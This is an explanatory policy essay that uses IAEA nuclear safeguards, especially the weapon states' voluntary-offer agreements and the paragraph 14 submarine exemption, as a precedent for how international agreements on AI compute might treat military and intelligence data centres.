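# Civilian and military separation in nuclear safeguards as a precedent for state AI compute

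## Nuclear safeguards and AI compute: the background

Researchers have proposed international agreements to limit or monitor AI compute, meaning the specialised chips used to train and run AI models and the data centres that hold them. The drafters of any such agreement would have to decide whether to cover compute used by armed forces and intelligence services. If they exempt it and there is a lot of it, the limits on everyone else may not achieve much, but if they include it, the states with the most chips may refuse to sign.

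Diplomats faced a similar problem with nuclear technology in the 1960s, and much of what they agreed is still in force. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, keeps account of nuclear material in peaceful use, inspects the places that hold it and monitors them with cameras and seals, so that it will notice if any material goes missing. This work is called safeguards. In 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. But its inspectors do not go everywhere. Five states with nuclear weapons choose which of their sites to offer for inspection, and India, which also has nuclear weapons, divided its mixed programme into civilian and military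 parts in 2006.

### Why the same plants serve electricity and weapons

The IAEA justified its early safeguards rules in their first paragraph, on the grounds that peaceful nuclear technology is "closely coupled" with the production of material for weapons. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) includes the 1968 version. The path of the nuclear fuel shows this coupling most clearly.

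Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, which splits easily and releases energy. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, so an enrichment plant turns the uranium into a gas and spins it through centrifuges that raise the share a little at each stage. Bomb designers want about 90%, and the same type of centrifuge can reach that level if the operator keeps feeding the product back through. By the standard formula for separation work, enriching natural uranium to 4% takes about two thirds of the effort needed to reach 90%.

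The other route to a bomb uses plutonium made in a reactor. As the fuel burns, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, a metal that hardly exists in nature and that also splits easily. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and separates it out. The owner can then use it in new reactor fuel or in a warhead. Weapon designers prefer plutonium from fuel removed early, so civilian and military reactors differ partly in their refuelling schedules.

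The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as the approximate amount from which nobody can rule out making a bomb. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* gives it as 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (20% or more), and 75 kg of contained uranium-235 for uranium enriched below 20%. The IAEA's deadline for detecting a diversion is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been through a reactor, three months if it has, and one year for low-enriched uranium.

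In June 2026, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States told the IAEA's board that inspectors could not verify 440 kg of Iranian highly enriched uranium, which had been unaccounted for over the past year. Their statement, in the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), adds that Iran is the only state without nuclear weapons to have enriched uranium to 60%. If the whole stock were at 60%, it would contain about 264 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities.

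### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, available from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), divides states into those with nuclear weapons and those without. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. India, which has never joined the treaty, first exploded a device in 1974, so it counts as a state without nuclear weapons under this definition, regardless of how many it builds.

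Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and may not help any state without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them. Under Article II, the other members promise not to receive or make nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them.

Article III covers verification, and its duties fall almost entirely on members without nuclear weapons. Each must accept IAEA safeguards on all its "source or special fissionable material" (in practice uranium, thorium and plutonium) in all its peaceful nuclear activities, on its own territory or anywhere under its control. The five nuclear-weapon states make no such promise about their own plants. Article III restricts them only on exports. No member may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, for peaceful use in a state without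 nuclear weapons unless safeguards will cover the material there.

The NPT has no clause exempting the weapon states' military sites from inspection because the duty to accept inspectors never applied to those states. For states without nuclear weapons, the duty covers "peaceful" nuclear activities, which leaves some room for military uses other than bombs. Fueling a submarine reactor is one such use, and a state's safeguards agreement has to deal with it separately.

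### The agreements that put safeguards into effect

The treaty sets the duty, and each state then signs its own agreement with the IAEA. These agreements come in three types, and a supplement called the Additional Protocol can accompany any of them.

| Agreement | Who has it | What it covers | What the IAEA may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | NPT members without nuclear weapons, and members of regional nuclear-weapon-free zones | All nuclear material in all peaceful activities | Declared material stayed in peaceful activities |
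| Voluntary-offer agreement | The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China | Facilities that the state offers and the IAEA then selects | Material in the selected facilities stayed in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as the agreement allows |
| Item-specific agreement | India, Israel and Pakistan | Only the material, facilities and other items that the agreement specifies | The items under safeguards stayed in peaceful activities |
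| Additional Protocol | Any state with one of the agreements above, if it chooses | More information for the IAEA and access to more places; states without a comprehensive agreement pick the measures they will accept | With a comprehensive agreement: all nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities |

The IAEA describes the scope of each type in its outline of safeguards agreements, and the last column paraphrases the findings it published for 2024. Small differences in the wording of these findings matter. A clean result for China or the United States covers only the plants that the IAEA picked from the state's own list, not the state's weapons complex. Clean results for India, Israel and Pakistan are similarly limited, but these states also promise not to use the listed items for "any military purpose", a wider ban than the one on explosives in a comprehensive agreement.

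The other difference is between "declared" material and "all" material. Under a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA has to check that the uranium and plutonium a state declares are where the state says they are, and that nothing is missing from the declaration. Checking that nothing is missing is much harder. In 1991 the IAEA uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, an NPT member with a comprehensive agreement. It began work on stronger methods in 1993, and the Additional Protocol followed in 1997.

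Even with the protocol, the IAEA needs time to reach the stronger finding that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. The IAEA (2025) counted 144 states with an Additional Protocol in force in June 2025, of which 138 had comprehensive agreements; the other six were the five weapon states and India. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency reached the stronger finding for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63. It could reach no conclusion about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. Almost three decades after the protocol's adoption, the IAEA can vouch for the absence of hidden material in only a little over half the states that accept both instruments.

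### AI compute, and why proposals start from chips

Modern AI runs on accelerators, chips that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Developers connect thousands of them, sometimes hundreds of thousands, into a cluster that works on one job. In training, the developer passes huge amounts of text or other data through a model and keeps adjusting its weights, the numbers that make up the model, until it performs well. Training a large model can occupy a big cluster for months. In inference, the chips run a finished model to answer users' questions. A single answer needs very little compute, but a service with millions of users can need as many chips as training did. The same cluster can usually do both kinds of work, and the operator switches between them by loading different software.

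The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives the usual case for controlling AI through chips. Training a leading model takes a great deal of compute, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, about a millionfold increase. Large clusters are physical objects in data centres, so outsiders have some chance of finding them. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but suppliers can decline to sell chips. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed and memory. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones, so a control system would need the cooperation of relatively few parties.

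That list could also describe uranium, and most people who propose compute agreements make the comparison. The board is more cautious about what follows from it. It thinks outsiders could verify some things now or in the near future, including the amount of compute, its rough location and how much of it goes to training or inference. Current techniques are not good enough to verify what happens inside a model. Developers could escape controls by renting data centres in another country, and smuggled chips are also a worry. Expert estimates for building the checks into the chips themselves range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility, so an agreement written today should not assume that such chips will exist.

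The simplest scheme in the brief is the hardest to apply to military use. A developer would notify its government, or an international body, before training a highly capable model, and the company providing the computing power would confirm the notice before granting access to its machines. The cloud provider acts as an independent check, much as a bank does when it verifies a customer's identity. State-held compute, meaning compute that a government owns, controls or has reserved for itself, may have no such check. A defence ministry that trains a model in its own data centre is both developer and provider, and the government it notifies is its own. The check would then have to come from outside the state. The board expects resistance to this, because even a data centre's location or capacity can reveal something of strategic value.

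### Exempting, declaring, separating and verifying

Arguments about military compute often confuse exemption, declaration, separation and verification, though a government could do any one of these and refuse the rest. Suppose a government joins an agreement to limit AI compute, and its defence ministry has a data centre with 50,000 accelerators. Exempting the site means that the limit does not apply there. Declaring it means telling the other parties that it exists, perhaps with an address and a chip count. Separating it means keeping its machines, staff and work apart from commercial computing, so that nothing useful passes between them. Verifying it means letting somebody outside the government check, for instance by counting the chips.

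Nuclear safeguards distinguish between exempting material and leaving a site outside the system. In the IAEA's 1968 rules, exemption covers only small amounts. A state can ask the agency to exempt up to 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium in total, which is an eighth of a significant quantity if it is all plutonium. There is a similar allowance for reactors that make no more than 100 g of plutonium a year. Safeguards can also be suspended while material is away for processing or research, and terminated once it has been used up, diluted past any nuclear use or replaced with an equivalent. None of these provisions applies to a weapons laboratory, which is outside safeguards because no agreement covers it. A government that asks for a "military exemption" for its chips could therefore mean either a small allowance within the system or the exclusion of a whole category of sites.

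Iran reported its uranium stock to the IAEA, but the agency has been unable to verify it since inspectors lost access, so its figures show only what was there before then. India shows that a state can decide for itself which of its nuclear plants are civilian and which are military, with outsiders checking only the civilian ones.

For compute, the most worrying arrangement is probably one that exempts government chips from the limit without separating them from commercial use. If the ministry's 50,000 chips are exempt and the ministry may sell time on them, a commercial developer that has used up its own allowance could train its next model there.

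## How the five weapon states keep military sites out of safeguards

The five nuclear-weapon states leave their weapons plants off the lists of sites they open to the IAEA under their voluntary-offer agreements. The American agreement is worth reading clause by clause. Its terms look odd to readers who don't know that it came out of a dispute mostly about trade.

### The promise of 1967

In 1967, while diplomats were still drafting the NPT, Japan and the European Community members without nuclear weapons objected to its inspection clause because they would have to open their civilian plants to the IAEA while the Americans and British would not. *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, published by the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, describes the worry as commercial. Inspectors might interfere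 with efficient operation and might learn industrial secrets from the plants and their records. A German company competing with an American one to sell reactors would face both risks alone. Negotiators tried to write inspections of the weapon states into the treaty and failed. By the end of the year, the dispute was a serious obstacle to bringing the big industrial countries into the treaty.

On 2 December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson tried to break the deadlock by saying that his own country was willing to live with the safeguards it wanted others to accept. He offered to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance", once safeguards applied under the treaty. Britain announced a similar offer two days later. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), by Colin Powell, then secretary of state, describes the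 American offer as critical to winning over countries such as Germany and Japan. The State Department had some reason to credit an American gesture, but its history also records that West Germany and Japan publicly stressed the importance of the offers.

The offer was meant only to show that American and British companies would face the same inspectors as their competitors, not to restrain the American arsenal. The preamble to the American agreement acknowledges that its purpose differs from that of the agreements with states without nuclear weapons.

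The next difficulty was paying for the inspections. In 1970 the IAEA's board set up a committee, in which nearly 50 governments took part, to work out the new safeguards agreements. The committee realised that the United States and Britain would have as many eligible facilities as all the states without nuclear weapons combined, so inspecting them all would double the safeguards budget. Australia and several other countries proposed full inspections only at plants that were of advanced design or mattered in international competition, with lighter safeguards at the rest. West Germany, Italy and Japan endorsed the idea. They had complained most about unequal treatment, but they accepted inspecting only a sample of plants as long as it included those of their commercial rivals.

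### The American agreement, step by step

The United States and the IAEA signed their safeguards agreement in 1977, and it entered into force on 9 December 1980. Under the agreement, the US government gives the IAEA a list of facilities that have no association with "activities with direct national security significance". The Department of Energy's *List of Facilities Eligible for Safeguards* covers only places that contain nuclear material, so a factory that makes centrifuges but holds no uranium would not be on it. The agreement does not define national security significance. The United States has sole authority to decide what qualifies and does not have to name the facilities it leaves out.

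The first list had more than 200 entries, which were commercial plants licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and some Department of Energy sites. More than 250 licensed facilities have been listed since 1980, according to the NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a web page last updated in December 2020. The NRC publishes its part of the list.

The IAEA alone then chooses which facilities on the list to inspect, although it has to avoid treating similar American companies differently. In 1981 it picked two commercial reactors and a fuel factory. Until 1988 it replaced them about every two years with two other reactors and another fuel factory, so that the burden moved from company to company. The American government can object to individual inspectors, but repeated refusals can go to the IAEA's board.

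The operator of a chosen site gives inspectors a description of its layout, capacity, flow of nuclear material and accounting methods. The operator also keeps records and reports on its stock, and the inspectors use the same procedures as at a similar plant in a country such as Japan. If a design is especially sensitive, the United States can insist that inspectors read the documents on American premises. It can also ask for a separate accounting zone around a process step that involves trade secrets.

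Sites in a lighter tier report to the IAEA but are not routinely inspected. They submit design information, let inspectors check it on site, and send in accounts. Australia and some others had wanted every eligible site to do at least this much, but the IAEA feared that the paperwork would overwhelm its staff, so it selects sites for this tier too. At the NRC's last update, four licensed facilities were sending accounts. The IAEA had inspected twelve since 1980, fewer than one in twenty of the licensed facilities that had ever been on the list.

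The United States can withdraw nuclear material from a selected site and send it to an unlisted one, as long as it notifies the IAEA first. Safeguards on the material end when it leaves. The United States can also remove an entire facility from the list at any time. It normally gives advance notice of the date and of the quantity and composition of the material inside, but it can give this information afterward in "exceptional circumstances". It needs neither the IAEA's consent nor proof of a security reason.

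A state can remove a plant from its safeguards list for innocent reasons, such as the cancellation of a project. In July 1983 the United States listed a new centrifuge enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, and the IAEA selected it for inspection the following month. For two years inspectors had the right to make a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls. The Department of Energy cancelled the project in June 1985 and shipped out the nuclear material in July, and the plant came off the list.

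Because of these exit rights, the stated objective of inspectors in the United States is to detect withdrawals that break the agreement's own procedures. The Department of Energy could move 8 kg of plutonium, one significant quantity, from a selected store to a warhead factory and still comply if it notified the IAEA beforehand. Sending the same plutonium to an unlisted university laboratory without notice would be a breach. The IAEA's board could then ask the United States to correct the breach and, if it refused, report it to the UN Security Council, where it has a veto. In Japan, using the plutonium for a warhead would itself be a violation, even with notice.

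The United States has also used its voluntary-offer agreement for a purpose it was not designed for, which is to show that disarmament will not be reversed. In 1993 President Bill Clinton announced that the country would place material it no longer needed for defence under IAEA safeguards. Highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium at Hanford, Washington, then came under inspection. But these inspections relied at least partly on the voluntary-offer agreement, which lets the United States withdraw material. Any assurance that the material will never return to weapons therefore has to come from a separate promise.

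### How the other four offers compare

*Voluntary Offer Agreement*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes the five agreements as covering "some or all" of each state's peaceful nuclear activities. The United States and Britain make all their civilian facilities eligible for safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024). China and Russia accept narrower coverage.

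Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, inspects every French facility that holds civilian nuclear material. The IAEA also inspects some of them. In 2024, it chose three of the 17 French facilities open to its regular inspections, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026). They were the reprocessing plant at La Hague, the Georges Besse enrichment plant and a factory at Marcoule that makes fuel containing plutonium. IAEA inspectors made ten visits and spent 61 person-days there.

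All five states also have an Additional Protocol, and the protocols differ most in the access they give the IAEA. In a state with a comprehensive agreement, the protocol gives the IAEA "complementary access", which lets it visit places outside its routine inspections to investigate whether the state has undeclared nuclear material. The table lists each state's access terms, what it offers for safeguards, and what the IAEA had under safeguards there in 2024, as the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace reports it.

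| State | What the state offers | Facilities under IAEA safeguards in 2024 | Complementary access under the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | All civilian facilities | 1 (a storage site) | Similar to that in states without weapons, but with a national-security exclusion |
| United Kingdom | All civilian facilities | 3 (an enrichment plant and two storage sites) | Limited |
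| France | 17 facilities open to regular IAEA inspection | 3 (a reprocessing plant, an enrichment plant and a fuel factory) | Limited |
| China | Some civilian facilities | 2 (a power reactor and an enrichment plant) | None |
| Russia | Some civilian facilities | 1 (a storage site) | None |

Of the five weapon states' protocols, the American one goes furthest but has the broadest reservations. The United States was the first weapon state to host a complementary access visit. Under the national-security exclusion, however, the government can refuse to apply any part of the protocol that would bring inspectors near activities of direct national security significance. Powell told the president that the United States had "sole discretion" over when to use the exclusion, and that the department concerned would decide. A department can instead choose managed access, which lets inspectors in under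 restrictions that protect secrets. States without nuclear weapons can also manage access, for example to protect commercial secrets, but not on these national-security grounds.

The exclusion also extends to civilian sites. Powell writes that the United States will have undeclared material and activities, some of them in its civilian nuclear programme, and that the IAEA "knows and accepts" this. An undeclared kilogram of plutonium would be alarming if an inspector found it in Germany, but might be no cause for concern in the United States.

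Powell gave two reasons for allowing access visits. The United States wanted to help the IAEA develop techniques for finding secret programmes in other countries, and it wanted other countries to sign protocols of their own. Many states without nuclear weapons had pressed it to go first, and 61 states had signed by the end of March 2002. Powell also assured the president that the American protocol contained "no arms control or disarmament undertakings".

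### How much the IAEA inspects

The five weapon states together had ten facilities under IAEA safeguards in 2024. They also had ten in 2023, when the IAEA's table listed 126 in Japan, 65 in Germany and 13 in Kazakhstan. The table slightly overstates the contrast because it includes planned plants and plants being decommissioned, so it still lists 21 power reactors in Germany. But the weapon states' share is very small however facilities are counted. The IAEA carried out checks at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide in 2024.

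The numbers change little from year to year. The United States and Russia each had one storage facility in both 2022 and 2024. China's number has fallen slightly, as a research reactor that Hiroshima for Global Peace listed in 2019 was no longer counted by 2022.

Some of the ten are very large plants, so a count of sites is a crude measure. Another measure is the amount of plutonium outside safeguards. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), the countries that publish their civilian stocks had about 379 tonnes of plutonium at the end of 2024, of which about 146 tonnes were under IAEA or Euratom safeguards. NPT members without weapons must put all of theirs under safeguards, so the other 232 tonnes must be in states with weapons. At 8 kg each, that is about 29,000 significant quantities. The owners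 have made various promises not to use it for military purposes, but no international inspectorate checks the stock. These figures cover only plutonium that the owners call civilian and exclude military plutonium.

Every year the IAEA publishes one finding for all five states. For 2024, it concluded that the safeguarded material in the facilities it had selected was either still in peaceful use or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements", Nuclear Engineering International reported. It reached the same conclusion for 2025, according to *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* on the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad.

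The IAEA's finding covers only the selected sites, not the hundreds of other civilian sites on the states' lists or the weapons complexes. It also allows for material withdrawn from safeguards, so the IAEA would write the same sentence if a state had moved tonnes of plutonium from a selected store to its weapons programme, provided that it followed the procedure. A weapon state could double its arsenal without affecting the finding.

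In its statement for 2022, the IAEA said there had been no withdrawals from selected facilities in France, Russia and the United Kingdom, but it did not say the same for China and the United States. A reader might guess that one of them had withdrawn something, but could not tell what, how much, or where it went.

### Britain after Euratom

As in France, Euratom inspectors used to cover all civilian plants in Britain, and the IAEA added its own checks at a few. When Britain left the European Union, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a British public body, took over Euratom's inspections under new regulations. Britain also signed a new voluntary-offer agreement with the IAEA.

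According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) *Safeguards Annual Report 2025*, the regulator made 20 inspections of its own in 2025, rated 18 of them green and asked for improvements after the other two. The IAEA designated four facilities on two sites and inspected them 31 times. ONR also sends the IAEA accounting reports for everything on offer, including the sites the IAEA did not choose. In 2025 it sent more than a thousand reports with about half a million lines of data, covering 67 accounting areas.

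International inspectors therefore visit far fewer British sites than before. At a reactor that the IAEA has not selected, the operator counts the material, the British regulator, ONR, checks the count, and the IAEA sees the paperwork. Nothing suggests that ONR does this badly, and the IAEA told it that it was satisfied with how Britain was meeting its obligations. But a foreign government that does not trust the British state now has less evidence it can rely on than when Euratom's inspectors did the checking.

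The IAEA has found differences between the records at British sites and the accounts that ONR submits. ONR says these arise when figures are converted between the reporting formats required by British regulations and by the IAEA agreement. It is still helping the IAEA to understand the differences.

Like the United States, Britain can remove facilities or withdraw material from safeguards for reasons of national security. ONR reports withdrawals to the IAEA every year, so the agency can add them up. ONR's published report mentions this duty but gives no quantities. The government and the IAEA have also agreed to bring a plutonium store at Sellafield, in north-west England, under safeguards when a new plant for repackaging the plutonium opens in 2028. This is meant to keep the amount under safeguards from shrinking as operators move cans out of the present stores.

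### The same rule for data centres

If governments copied these terms into an agreement on AI compute, a state would list its civilian data centres, an international inspectorate would pick some of them, and the operators would report how many accelerators they had. A state with 60 large data centres might list 50, leaving off ten that work for its armed forces and intelligence services, and the inspectorate might visit five a year.

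Inspecting a sample of that size would not catch much by itself. If one of the 50 listed operators were under-reporting its chips, the inspectors would have a one in ten chance of visiting it in a given year. If five were doing it, the chance of visiting at least one would be about 42%. Under strict rotation, inspectors would visit each site once every ten years, and a developer could train many models between visits. The inspectorate would do better if every listed site had to submit accounts, as in Britain. It could then check the accounts against chip suppliers' sales records and through inspections.

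Other states would know which commercial data centres were open to inspection, including their names if the inspected state published its list as the NRC does. They would also have some evidence that the inspected state's companies were subject to the same intrusion as their own. The inspectorate would gain experience of working in very large data centres without exposing customers' data, which nobody has much practice in yet.

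They would learn almost nothing about the other ten. The state would not have to disclose that they existed, how many chips they held or what those chips were doing. Even the results from the listed sites would mostly stay with the inspectorate. Under the American agreement, the IAEA may not share what it learns with other governments, apart from specific information for its board. It may publish summaries only if the board decides to and the United States agrees. A foreign ministry trying to track a rival's compute would get one sentence a year, probably worded much like the IAEA's.

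The right of withdrawal would do the most damage. A defence ministry could take 20,000 accelerators from a listed data centre after sending a notice. The state could also remove the whole building from the list without moving any hardware, and in exceptional circumstances it could do so without warning. If the agreement limited how much compute a developer could use for training, the state could delist a data centre the day before an oversized run began. The inspectorate would know that the site had been delisted, and the removal of a country's largest data centre would strongly suggest that something was happening, but the inspectorate would have no right to find out what.

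The American exclusion covers any facility "associated with" national security activities. Cloud companies rent the same data centres to armies and to ordinary businesses, so under that wording a government could honestly conclude that most of its big data centres were excluded and list only the small ones.

Whether any of this matters depends on what the agreement is for. The nuclear offers satisfied Germany and Japan because their complaint was about commercial burdens, and inspecting a few plants was enough to answer it. Some states without weapons still call the arrangement discriminatory, but most of them joined the NPT and stayed. The treaty let the five keep their weapons, so letting them withdraw plutonium for a warhead did not undo anything other states had won. A compute agreement between rival powers would probably be meant to limit the rivals themselves. If each of them decided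 which of its data centres counted, the agreement would limit only the compute they were willing to include.

Reports of chip deliveries might recover part of the missing information. Alongside its voluntary offer, the United States made separate commitments to tell the IAEA about its imports and exports of nuclear material. If the makers of advanced chips reported their deliveries by country in the same way, other states could subtract the chips in a country's listed data centres from the total it had received. A country that had received 3 million accelerators and listed data centres holding 2.4 million would have about 600,000 somewhere else. Some of those would be broken, resold abroad or in small company server rooms, and smuggled chips would not appear in the total. The subtraction would give only a rough estimate of the unlisted compute, but the IAEA's yearly finding includes no estimate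 of the weapon states' military plutonium.

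## Military exemptions for states without nuclear weapons

States without nuclear weapons can also take nuclear material out of safeguards for military use, though on stricter terms than those for the five weapon states. They may not make weapons with it, and they must agree terms with the IAEA and tell it how much they are taking. The material goes back under safeguards if it returns to peaceful use. Governments mostly want this exemption for submarine reactors. The rule dates from 1972, and by November 2026 no state had completed the procedure, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*.

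### Paragraph 14, condition by condition

The exemption is in paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for comprehensive safeguards agreements. It became Article 14 of the Australian and South Korean agreements and, with changes, Article 13 of Brazil's. In *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, former IAEA official Tariq Rauf (2025) credits Italy and West Germany with its inclusion in the model. Both had pointed out during the NPT negotiations that the treaty's inspection clause did not cover military uses other than weapons. Rauf (2022) complained that the IAEA quoted the drafting committee's records in its report on Australia's submarines but had not opened them to researchers. Outsiders therefore have little evidence beyond the text of what the drafters meant.

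A state that wants to use the exemption must first tell the IAEA what the activity is. It must also make clear that it has not already promised, under an agreement the IAEA verifies, to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and that nobody will use the material for nuclear explosives while it is outside safeguards. Laura Rockwood, a former senior lawyer at the IAEA, explains in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017) that an earlier peaceful-use promise keeps the material out of submarines even if the IAEA has suspended safeguards under the older agreement.

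The state and the IAEA then make an "arrangement" that identifies, "to the extent possible", the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, and of any exports of it. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful nuclear activity.

The IAEA has to agree to each arrangement, but only to its reporting, procedures and timing, including when the uranium leaves safeguards. Its agreement may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity", according to the text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The agency therefore has no say in whether the country should have a submarine and no right to learn how the reactor works.

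Paragraph 14 does not limit the quantity or enrichment of the exempted material, and it does not say what inspectors may do during the exemption. The role of the IAEA's board is also vague. In 1978 Australia asked the agency whether any use of the paragraph would come before the board. The director general replied that his staff would have to report every notice, arrangement and breach, and that the board would then take "the appropriate action". He did not say whether that could include rejecting an arrangement.

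Paragraph 14 still places stricter conditions on a state than the weapon states' exclusion does. The United States can permanently withdraw material from safeguards without the IAEA's agreement, and it does not have to report the total it holds outside safeguards. A state using paragraph 14 must keep the IAEA informed of that total for as long as the exemption lasts.

### Four submarine programmes

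Canada was the first state to approach the IAEA about an exemption, in the late 1980s. It planned to send its own uranium to a nuclear-weapon state, which would enrich it, make it into fuel and return it inside a reactor. The main issue in the talks was when the uranium would leave safeguards. One Canadian option was to withdraw it before it left Canada, leaving it outside safeguards during enrichment, fuel-making and the return shipment. The IAEA's staff wanted the exemption to start as late as possible. Under their plan, Canada would declare the finished fuel before it arrived, add it to the national inventory and only then withdraw it.

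The IAEA was in a weak bargaining position because Canada was also considering a direct military-to-military transfer that would bypass paragraph 14. The director general thought this undesirable on legal and policy grounds. To keep Canada within the procedure, the agency offered two plans, the one it preferred and another that allowed the early withdrawal. Canada cancelled the submarine program before choosing between them.

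Brazil argues that submarine propulsion is a peaceful use of nuclear energy. It agreed on this with Argentina in 1991, and the safeguards agreement that the two countries signed with the IAEA that year reflects this position. The agreement covers material in "all nuclear activities", omitting the word "peaceful", and Article 13 provides for "special procedures" where the IAEA's model agreement allows safeguards not to be applied. Brazil interprets this to mean that submarine fuel remains under safeguards, but of a different kind.

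The difference may be smaller in practice. The two countries' joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), has its own guidelines for propulsion. Rockwood notes that the guidelines suspend inspections, access to operating records and routine reports while the material is in use. ABACC keeps a record of the material's total quantity and composition, and of transfers abroad, which is close to what paragraph 14 requires.

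Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to discuss the special procedures, according to the IAEA's *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2024). A Brazilian working paper for NPT members, published by the United Nations, adds that the heads of the IAEA and of its safeguards department have visited the submarine facilities, and that further visits will help work out the details. Rauf (2026) writes in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* that the talks had reportedly made more initial progress than Australia's by early 2026, but they were still going on in November. There is time to finish them, since the navy has officially postponed the submarine's launch to 2038, according to Ekonomim's *Brezilya nükleer denizaltı projesini 2038 yılına erteledi*.

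Australia plans to acquire eight submarines through AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. Critics worry most about the submarines' fuel. Brazil intends to keep its fuel below 20% uranium-235, but the American and British reactors use uranium at 93 to 97.3%. A tonne of uranium at 93% contains about 37 significant quantities, compared with fewer than three at just under 20%. But the reactors will arrive as complete welded units that need no refuelling, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess fuel or open the cores. Rauf asks whether a later government could reverse those promises.

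Australia's talks were also unfinished in June 2026. Australia told the IAEA's board that they covered how to divide the programme into accounting zones and how to safeguard its new sites (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 11*, 2026). Inspectors had already visited relevant places and taken environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work. Australia, Britain and the United States support sending the finished arrangement to the board for "appropriate action", nearly the same words the director general used in 1978.

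South Korea also formally asked to start consultations with the IAEA in September 2026, as The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reported. It plans to build its own reactors and make the fuel from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20%. A foreign ministry official told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would not provide nuclear material if the talks with the IAEA went badly. A country that has to import enriched uranium therefore has more reason than Brazil, which enriches its own, to accept more checks than paragraph 14 requires.

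### Whether an arrangement can close the gap

Rauf calls paragraph 14 a loophole and expects it to put several tonnes of enriched uranium, some of it weapon-grade, outside the IAEA's accounts. The agency would lose "continuity of knowledge", its unbroken record of where material is and what has happened to it. The IAEA's deadlines for detecting a diversion of highly enriched uranium are one to three months, but an Australian reactor core could be outside its accounts for 33 years.

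The record of total quantity also becomes less useful over time, because a reactor consumes some of its uranium-235 and the amount depends on how long and how hard the navy runs it. To check that the right amount had come back, the IAEA would need to measure the spent fuel and know something about how the submarine was operated, which a navy is likely to keep secret. It is also unclear when safeguards on the spent fuel would resume. Australia will have to store and dispose of it, according to TRT World's *Australia signs deal with US, UK to exchange nuclear secrets under AUKUS*, and paragraph 14 does not say whether a naval waste store counts as a peaceful activity.

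The AUKUS governments reply that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval propulsion. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) argues that the treaty allows transfers at any enrichment level, provided they are not for weapons and respect safeguards. The three governments also say that the IAEA will be able to confirm that Australia has diverted no declared material and has no undeclared material or activities.

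That depends on what the arrangement contains. Rauf proposes terms that would meet much of his own objection. For Australia, inspectors would measure the uranium before the supplier seals the reactor, give each unit an identifying mark and put tamper-indicating seals on the reactor compartment. They would check the seals in port at least once a year and compare the marks again before disposal. He puts question marks beside many of these measures, including the seals. For Brazil, which will have to refuel, he wants inspectors present whenever the navy loads or removes fuel, so that they can count each piece. *Safeguards and nuclear-powered submarines*, da Silva's article in a Brazilian navy journal, also sets out a model for special procedures.

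Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153) allows states without nuclear weapons to withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for use in submarine reactors, as defenders of the exemption say, but it does not require any of the checks that would make the exemption safe. A diversion would be hard to hide if a state's arrangement with the IAEA included seals and regular port inspections. Under the minimum terms, the IAEA would have only the declared quantity and composition of the material and the state's promise not to use it in weapons.

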